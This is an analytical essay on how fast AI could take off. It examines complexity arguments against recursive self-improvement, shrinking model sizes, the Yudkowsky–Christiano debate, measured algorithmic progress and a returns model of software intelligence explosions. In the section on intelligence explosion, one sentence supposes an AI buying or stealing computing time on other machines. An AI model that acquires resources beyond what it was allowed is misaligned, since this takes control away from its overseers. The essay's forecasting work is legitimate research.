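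*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that self-reproducing automata have a critical size. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while each machine above it can build one more complex than itself, so the process may become "explosive". He had no clear definition of this threshold. If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, a deterministic machine cut off from the world can't build a more complex machine, however large it is. Living things can have more complex descendants, partly because random mutations keep adding new information to their genes.

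### Where the argument fails

The inequality is correct, but Anton's assumption that better programs are more complex is false. A commenter on the post imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The second stores only the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second is shorter and predicts better. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he noted that a mind could raise its complexity by swallowing "a bucket of random bits" without becoming any cleverer.

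Other commenters repaired the argument by assuming that p₁ is already the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. Any better program must then be at least as long, and p₁ may be unable to write it. But the first AI able to improve itself is very unlikely to be the shortest possible program at its level, because people will have written it with some redundancy and no general method exists for finding the shortest version.

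Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. AlphaZero after one game against itself and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same complexity, because their source code differs only in the about four characters that set the number of games. Yet the second version would play Go much better and take far longer to train. Similarly, an AI that rewrote its own code to run a thousand times faster would gain nothing by this measure.

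Finzi and colleagues take AlphaZero as evidence that the classical theory is incomplete. The rules of Go and AlphaZero's training algorithm are both short, so the theory implies that its large network contains almost no information. They propose a different measure, called epiplexity, of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Roughly, it is the size of the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computation could just apply the rules, but a limited observer does better by also learning which shapes emerge and how they move, which the rules don't state. Computation can therefore create information that is useful to a real machine, even though an infinitely fast machine would have had it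 from the start.

Yudkowsky gave the extreme example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner. The winner can be no more complex than the program, since running the program is enough to reproduce it. He accepted that a closed system without true randomness cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, but he argued that this does not matter, because a short program could produce a whole civilisation far more capable than the person who wrote it.

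A more technical version of the objection uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for all others. At best, a program can do it for all programs up to a size about equal to its own complexity. Some people infer that a mind has to absorb complexity from outside before it can solve harder problems. Yudkowsky answered that a program's complexity sets only an upper limit, that real programs are nowhere near that limit, and that extra bits do not by themselves bring a program closer to it.

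The objection is right that some facts can only be learned by observation. If someone flips a coin out of sight, an AI can't tell how it landed, and can't design a successor that can. But an AI connected to the world can observe a great deal, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* lists ways it could make better use of information already within reach, such as drawing more of the conclusions that follow from what it knows or studying recordings that no AI has yet watched. The data term in the inequality is also very large. Ten trillion tokens, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 20 terabytes, a hundred times as much as the example model's weights. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, the limit would be far too high to constrain the model.

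*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises another objection, which these replies don't answer. It argues that training a model to reproduce its own outputs does not in itself improve the model. A self-improving system needs a way to propose changes and a standard for judging them that goes beyond similarity to its current version. AlphaZero had such a standard because the rules of Go determine who wins. Proof checkers and software tests can provide one for mathematics and programming, but business strategy has no equivalent test that gives results in seconds. This requirement limits where a closed training loop will work, but it doesn't prevent a simpler design from being more capable.

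### The genome and the trained network

The human genome is the best-known evidence that a powerful mind can have a short design. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much.

In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky calls the brain "not a very complicated artifact" compared with Microsoft's Windows Vista, because most of the human genome's 750 megabytes are probably junk. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a later conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, he estimates that the instructions for neural wiring take about 7.5 megabytes, assuming that 90% of the genome is junk and a tenth of the rest describes that wiring.

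The comparison with the trillion-weight network is misleading, because the genome does not contain what an adult knows. Yudkowsky said so himself, adding that the spinal cord alone probably holds more information than the wiring instructions. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a list of all the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, around a million times what the genome can hold, so human genes can only supply rules for growing the connections. By contrast, the genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* could specify every connection between its 302 neurons, because it can hold 200 million bits and a complete table of which neurons connect takes only about 90,000.

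The genome therefore corresponds to the code that builds and trains a network, and the adult brain corresponds to the weights.

| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for building the learner | 750 MB for the whole genome, perhaps 7.5 MB for the brain | Training code, often a few megabytes or less without the software libraries it uses |
| What exists after learning | At least 125 TB of cortical connections | 2 TB for a trillion 16-bit weights |

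On these figures, the brain is not the simpler system in either row. One commenter on Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander pictured the 7.5 megabytes as holding roughly what AI researchers keep in their code repositories (learning algorithms, network layouts, settings and a definition of reward), plus reflexes and the control of the heartbeat. The genome is good evidence that the instructions for a general learner can be short, but a transformer's instructions already are, so the comparison gives little reason to expect designs to become much shorter. If Byrnes is right about a simple core, the brain's advantage is how little computation it needs, which the number of base pairs doesn't measure.

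Genes may carry some finished abilities as well as rules for learning. Spiders, for example, build webs without being taught. Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill a similarly compact set of instructions could carry, using a network with 600,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. They trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 parameters, to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the large one. When they rebuilt the large network from these predictions, it recognised 94% of digits before any further training, at a compression of 322 to 1. At 1,038 to 1, it recognised 79%. However, the task was easy, and the compressed digit network gave no head start in learning to recognise clothes. The researchers also found the small network by repeatedly training the large one, so it depended on the large network's learning and did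 not replace it.

The 7.5-megabyte figure is uncertain. Commenters on the 2011 debate pointed out that DNA in a glass of water doesn't grow into a brain, because it needs a cell full of molecular machinery. Similarly, a computer program may be short only because it calls on a huge library. In Kolmogorov's terms, translating from the "language" of cells into that of computers adds a fixed amount to the length of the description, and nobody knows how large that amount is. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) goes further than the commenters and describes the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

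### How quickly language models have shrunk

Researchers can measure how a language model's ability relates to its size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's own number of parameters. They trained small reference models, the largest with about 800 million parameters, and fitted one curve from size to prediction error and another from error to test scores. They then read the curves backwards to convert any score into an equivalent size. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

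They applied this to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density doubled about every three months. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best small models of 2024 reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the team later extended the analysis to 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls almost elevenfold in a year. If the trend held, a model with 9.3 billion parameters could match the example model's test scores after one year, and one with about 860 million after two.

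Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the gain in these small models to more and better training data. The first Llama learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 from 15 trillion, so a model of the same size took nearly eleven times as much computation to train. Developers have partly made up for smaller size with longer training. That makes good commercial sense when they train a model once and then run it for millions of users, but a small team with a few chips gains much less from it. Some of the improvement may also be illusory, because test questions can leak into the training data.

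Quantisation also saves space, by storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters would take 52 gigabytes. The 4-bit version takes 14 gigabytes, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, which tracks the models that fit on a MacBook Pro. That version scored 31 on a general index of ability, while a 4-bit version of the older GLM-4.5-Air scored 23 and took 57 gigabytes. The best score on such a laptop rose from 10 to 47 in two years. Quantisation can't contribute much more to these gains, since even going from 16 bits to 2 saves only a factor of eight, and few bits are left to remove.

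Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and pruning, which removes the weights that seem to matter least. Both produce smaller models, but Xiao and colleagues found that they usually lower the density. Only one of the compressed models they compared, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original, a model three times its size. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained the others for long enough. Distillation also requires an existing large model, so it spreads an ability to cheaper machines after expensive ones have it.

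### What does not compress

The need to store facts limits how far a model can shrink. A clever reader can work out the answer to a physics problem, but not the year a particular bridge opened. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained networks on artificial collections of facts and found that they could store at most about 2 bits per parameter, even with weights quantised to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Models reach this limit only if they see each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures they store about 1 bit per parameter, according to results summarised in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), which also cites a higher estimate of 3.6 bits.

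If facts can't be compressed, newer models should know no more than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions, from common knowledge to the specialities of little-known researchers. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Over a similar set of models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size, so models have been needing fewer parameters to reason equally well but not to store the same facts.

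A small but powerful design could get around this limit by looking things up. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store about 250 megabytes of facts, but a system that reasons well could search a disk for the rest. The limit would matter more for skills that depend on having many facts in mind at once, such as noticing that two obscure results in different fields fit together. None of these experiments measured how much of expert ability depends on such skills.

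The number of parameters needed for a given level of capability has so far fallen steadily, with the densest models following a fairly smooth exponential curve whose slope rose by half after the release of ChatGPT. A design that suddenly cut the necessary parameters to a thousandth would amount to ten halvings, or about 35 months of progress at the Tsinghua team's rate. By Grace's measure, that would be a discontinuity of nearly three years. However, the densest models are nearly all transformers, so their history is weak evidence about what a different design could do. The trend is also in parameters, whereas Byrnes predicts a thousandfold fall in training computation, which has often risen as models have become smaller.

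## A single algorithmic discovery

A single new idea, such as a better training method or one added component, could make AI far more capable on existing chips. The design would not have to become simpler, and no AI would have to improve itself.

### How one idea could have a sudden effect

Martin and Eth use the term "missing gear" for the last part a machine needs before it can do anything useful. Yudkowsky's example from AI is a neural network that starts to work only after its programmers learn about batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals between layers. The day before they learn about it, they have already written nearly all of the final code, but the network still has almost none of its final ability.

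A modest improvement can also have a sudden effect if a task has many steps. Suppose an AI has to get 100 steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% accuracy it will finish in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. One discovery that raised the accuracy from 95% to 99.9% would turn a nearly useless system into a fairly reliable one. Forecasters who counted only finished tasks would get almost no warning, though they might see the improvement coming if they also tracked errors on single steps.

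Yudkowsky compared this sort of threshold with a nuclear pile, in which each generation of a chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about one neutron in 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies the starting number by about 22,000. But a chain reaction is a feedback process, so the comparison fits self-improving AI better than it fits a single discovery.

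The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, doubted that thresholds would matter much, because people would do whatever AI couldn't. In the example above, an employee who checks each step and redoes the failed ones can get useful work out of the 95% system. The employer gains a little more each time the system needs less correction, so the last improvement brings only part of the total benefit. Ngo's point holds as long as people can recognise the mistakes and keep up with the work. It applies less to tasks that no person can do.

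### The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Christiano wrote an essay in 2018 arguing for a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky replied to it section by section in an online chat on 14 September 2021, and the two then argued until after midnight.

Christiano thought that a single insight rarely transforms a technology when many people are looking for improvements and large profits are at stake. If one system could transform the world, a slightly worse one would already be very valuable, so somebody would build the worse one first. Its profits would attract more investment, and competitors would use up the easy gains before anyone reached the more powerful system. He agreed that individual projects often lack some crucial trick, but he didn't expect the leading projects to lack one. He was generally surprised when research produced something worth far more than the research had cost.

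He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected that to reach trillions before AI became powerful enough for a takeoff. He did not see AlphaGo as a problem for his view. Earlier Go programs had often been written by one programmer, while AlphaGo came from a large laboratory, so the sudden progress partly reflected a sudden rise in effort. Even so, he estimated that the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress.

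Yudkowsky answered that having most of the technology is different from having most of the effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but much less than 10% of humanity's influence. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He argued that historians can always find a precursor, but it may have come only hours earlier or been useless.

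He also doubted that investors would know which approach to AI to fund. DeepMind built AlphaGo with about 15 people and a large company's computers. Many companies were paying for better software at the time, but no other team with similar resources was building anything like it. Similarly, one laboratory might spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Profits would not necessarily reveal the right approach in advance, since regulators can take years to approve a product and a prototype can be far ahead of anything on sale. He accepted that powerful AI might come from an approach many groups were already pursuing, but he objected to assuming so without evidence.

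Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to agree on a bet. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's theory predicted strange events only at the end, when nobody could collect on a bet. Yudkowsky asked whether graphs of AI progress showed a jump when transformers were added. Christiano thought they did not, though he had only one good graph in mind.

Since then, companies have concentrated their spending on large language models. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for improvements to those models, which thousands of well-paid people are trying to find. It is weaker for a design that few people are working on, such as the undiscovered brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

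### Whether somebody would already have found it

Barnett gave three reasons why past insights look more important than they were. Some date from a time when few people were trying to advance AI, so easy discoveries were still available. Others had smaller effects than people assumed, once someone measured them. Still others had clear precursors and became popular only when computers grew powerful enough to run them. For an insight to qualify as one that could cause foom, he required it to increase effective compute more than 10,000-fold within a year.

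Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose shape any earlier bat maker could have tried. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases. Nuclear chain reactions are arguably another exception, though physicists built a working reactor within about four years of discovering fission. Byrnes also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

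Computer science offers a better example. Quanta Magazine's *Undergraduate Upends a 40-Year-Old Data Science Conjecture* (2025) describes how Andrew Krapivin, a student at Rutgers University, invented a new kind of hash table. Hash tables are a standard way to store data so that a program can find it quickly. People have used them since the 1950s, and they are among the most thoroughly studied data structures. Krapivin's version was faster than a 1985 conjecture allowed, and his former professor at first doubted that it could be right.

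Byrnes's most famous example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2025 he pointed out that it was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize and the certainty of fame. He doubted that billions of dollars from companies would necessarily have settled it, and he argued that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

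The history still partly supports Byrnes. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years even though a proof existed, so a long and unsuccessful search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The history gives less support to his doubt about money, because companies that had invested billions in AI did produce the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this took about six weeks of work. However, the companies had spent the money on AI in general, not on this problem.

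It is not yet clear whether the proof is simple. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. He says in the announcement reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he expects others to simplify it greatly, probably soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said the problem would need either new mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

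Christiano was also right that a weaker version would come first. On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a less precise statement about the same function. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The weaker result came 45 days before the stronger one, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. A precursor therefore doesn't guarantee a long warning, at least in a field that AI has made much faster.

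The proof also suggests that language models may do more to find a new AI algorithm than Byrnes expects. He thinks they will help only as other research tools do, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch, but Alpöge says he chose the direction himself and Claude then far outpaced him. Mathematics does have an advantage over AI research, because a computer can check a proof with certainty, while a new learning algorithm may need an expensive training run before anyone knows how good it is.

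### How smooth past progress was

Grace, whose measure of discontinuity Barnett used, compared progress in algorithms with progress in hardware for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of general problem-solving software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her 2013 conclusion that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. She thought even these figures were optimistic, partly because people tend to measure the problems on which they are making fast progress.

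AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, later searched the history of technology for larger jumps in progress. By 2020 it had found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. But the researchers were looking for such cases, and several of the ten, such as a giant steamship and a very long bridge, came from building bigger, not from a single new insight.

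Language models now provide more direct evidence. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular advances. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the newer components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested since the older networks together cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other advances they didn't test, the total gain on a small computing budget was less than a hundredfold.

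Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at several sizes. The LSTM, the standard network for language before transformers, reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of training. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to predict text fairly poorly, and about a twenty-ninth to predict it better. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, their estimates were as follows.

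| Advance | Computation saved, by factor | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The better balance between data and parameters dates from 2022, when researchers found that developers should increase both at the same rate. Earlier advice had favoured much larger networks.

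One discovery therefore accounts for most of the measured progress, rather than many small steps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. But the transformer also illustrates Barnett's last two reasons. Translation programs already used attention, its central operation, and the transformer's full advantage appeared only as budgets grew. A factor of 77 would be about four years of progress at the average rate in the earlier study. Even a factor of 352 is only about two and a half orders of magnitude, and Barnett requires four.

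These numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and the gap might be smaller with a well-tuned LSTM. The study leaves out reasoning models, which "think" at length before answering. It cites another estimate that the switch to reasoning models is equivalent to using ten times more training computation, though these models also take more computation to run.

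The dependence on scale also means that measured algorithmic progress can look steady even when a developer discovers nothing new. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If a developer used the same improved transformer every year and only enlarged the budget at that rate, its measured advantage over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two.

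The amount of computation available can both allow a sudden jump from a better algorithm and limit its size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training computation to use them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computation and algorithms that can use only 10. A discovery that lets them use 1,000 would raise the laboratory's ability tenfold, because it has only 100 units. The usual method, which multiplies computation by the quality of the algorithms, would predict a hundredfold rise. The rest of that gain would require more chips.

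On the other hand, a valuable idea could look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small experiments that researchers use to choose what to pursue. Researchers in a crowded field might then overlook it for years, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, until somebody tried it on a large cluster and the whole advantage appeared in one training run. It would still help a big laboratory much more than a small team with a few chips.

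### Limits from computational hardness

Some critics think that mathematics rules out a dramatic discovery, because many useful problems are too hard for any algorithm. Computer scientists classify problems by how solving time grows with problem size. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. One example is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its length, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a short enough route when one exists.

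Most experts believe that P and NP differ. If so, no algorithm can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP. Planning, scheduling and many forms of reasoning include problems at least this hard. Critics conclude that even a brilliant new AI would do only slightly better than existing ones.

The writer Ramez Naam supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the machine's own level. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that this can't be right as it stands, because the machine could match its own level by copying itself.

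Gwern also questions nearly every step of the wider argument. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly need good answers in ordinary cases. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, researchers found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (Eurasia Review, 2026) uses a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden to show how much work it takes to prove that a route is the shortest. The computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found the route in March 2003, and a delivery company could have used it that day. Proving that no shorter one existed took another fourteen months, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine.

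Approximation doesn't always help. A participant in an online debate about foom noted that for some problems, getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it, and breaking a code requires the exact key. But the theory also ignores constant factors, so two systems that face the same growth in difficulty can differ a thousandfold in speed. Small advantages also add up. By the ratings that Gwern uses, the best chess program of 2016 would score 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern's reply removes the supposed barrier, but it gives no reason to expect any particular discovery.

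Several of the supposed limits were unproved, and AI has begun to challenge them. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed it, is helping to organise an independent review of both announcements. He told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December.

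### What a lower exponent is worth

The size of a theoretical breakthrough can differ greatly from its practical effect. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of research had produced only slight savings. Computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the hypothesis that no algorithm could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowers it from 2 to 1.9992.

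For a list of a billion numbers, the ratio of the old number of steps to the new one, ignoring constants, is

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 = (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

The old method takes 10¹⁸ steps and the new one about 9.84 × 10¹⁷, a saving of 1.6%. If each step were one operation, the example cluster would finish in 0.984 seconds instead of one second. To halve the time, the list would have to contain about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even the 1.6% saving ignores the new method's constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. On any list a real computer could hold, the textbook method would almost certainly be faster.

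The discovery was nevertheless deep, and it applied to many problems. The algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Ordinary fast methods calculate every entry, whereas this one skips each branch of the calculation that leads only to unwanted results. Researchers had already shown how to convert many other problems into this one, mainly to argue that this one was hard. Combined with the new algorithm, those conversions also gave faster methods for finding shortest paths in a network, comparing tree structures and many other tasks. Yudkowsky expects a key insight to have this kind of breadth, but the practical gain in each case was almost zero.

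It also weakens the claim that somebody would already have found a valuable idea. The main ingredients were published in 1981 and 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Once the answer was known, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month. But there was little money in the problem, so Christiano could still expect fewer such oversights where large profits are at stake.

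There is certainly a financial incentive to speed up matrix multiplication, since it makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running neural networks. In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered the best known exponent from just under 2.372 to 2.25. For two square matrices with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes about 10¹² multiplications, while 10,000^2.25 is 10⁹. If the constant factor multiplying that figure were small, the same chips could do this work up to a thousand times faster. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. It is unknown whether anyone can reduce the constant factor enough to make it faster.

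## AI that improves AI software: how the loop speeds up or dies out

When AI systems do AI research, each software improvement makes the researchers better or more numerous, which can help produce the next improvement without any new chips. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and later ones take more work. The software loop speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and dies out if it doesn't.

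In 2013 Yudkowsky replied to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which Good had thought beyond question. Yudkowsky said the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which nobody had measured. He took up an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers had called the "proportionality thesis", that any increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the second increase is always smaller than the first, the gains shrink with each round.

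### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when the fragments of split atoms decay. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because the average generation would have been about 1,200 times shorter. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it returns.

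Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns diminish so steeply that self-improvement hardly matters. For example, an AI might get back only the natural logarithm of the units of thought it invests in itself. If it invests 1,000 units, the first round returns 6.908. Adding them to the next investment raises the return to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over the world's intellectual work and economic growth rises smoothly, perhaps until output doubles every year or even every month. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly, to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves its own software, or buys or steals time on other machines, so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

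Yudkowsky's case for an explosion drew on human evolution. He noted that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called the comparison greatly oversimplified. People have also never been able to use the benefits of farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. But the fossil record shows how brains responded to natural selection, and software may respond to research quite differently.

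Chess programs seem to offer closer evidence, but their record can be used to argue for either a fizzle or an explosion. Multiplying a program's computing power by a given factor has added roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. However, Toby Ord of Oxford University points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player three times as strong as another has three-to-one odds of beating them. A program whose Elo rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially by this measure.

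### The returns parameter

Recent work avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how efficiently software uses computation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

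Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and an endless series adds up to eight months. Improvements become harder to find in both examples, but the second loop speeds up because the number of papers needed grows by half while the number of AIs doubles.

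The returns parameter r expresses this as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If S is the efficiency of the software and E is all the research done so far, then

S ∝ E^r, or equivalently E ∝ S^(1/r)

With chips fixed, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, so E grows at a rate proportional to S. The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of E, which gives

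(dS/dt) / S = r × (dE/dt) / E ∝ S / S^(1/r) = S^(1−1/r)

The numerator, S, is the size of the workforce. The denominator, S^(1/r), is the research already done, which indicates how many of the easy ideas have been used up. When S doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1−1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. At r = 1, the two effects cancel, so growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results for different values of r are as follows.

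| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain | Time at which the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 34 months | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 48 months | 75 months | 110 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | 120 months | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 119 months | 642 months | Never |

The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in 2025, mostly through human research. They guess that the doubling time would fall to a month or two once AI could do all the work, because a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If the first doubling took one month, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long. Even the loop with r = 0.7, which is dying out, would then make software 32 times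 as efficient in just under ten months. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems were improving by very roughly that much in a year from better software and more hardware combined.

The first AI able to do this research might also need an enormous amount of computing power. If it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The first doubling would then take longer, though each gain in efficiency would also reduce the computing power each copy needs.

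In the basic model, twice as many researchers do twice as much research. In practice they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Suppose doubling the workforce multiplies research output by only 2^λ, where λ is less than 1. The loop still speeds up only if r is above 1, but each doubling now takes 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. With r = 2 and λ = ½, the factor is 0.84 instead of 0.71, and the formula reaches infinity after 75 months instead of 41.

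### Why no real loop reaches infinity

Each copy of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example performs 10¹³ operations a second to produce 50 tokens a second. After 43 doublings of efficiency, a copy would do the same work with about one operation a second. When r = 2, the formula reaches this point 36 seconds before it goes to infinity, and the next doubling takes about 11 seconds. Nobody could design, train and test a new AI in that 11 seconds, and no program could produce 50 tokens a second with about one operation a second.

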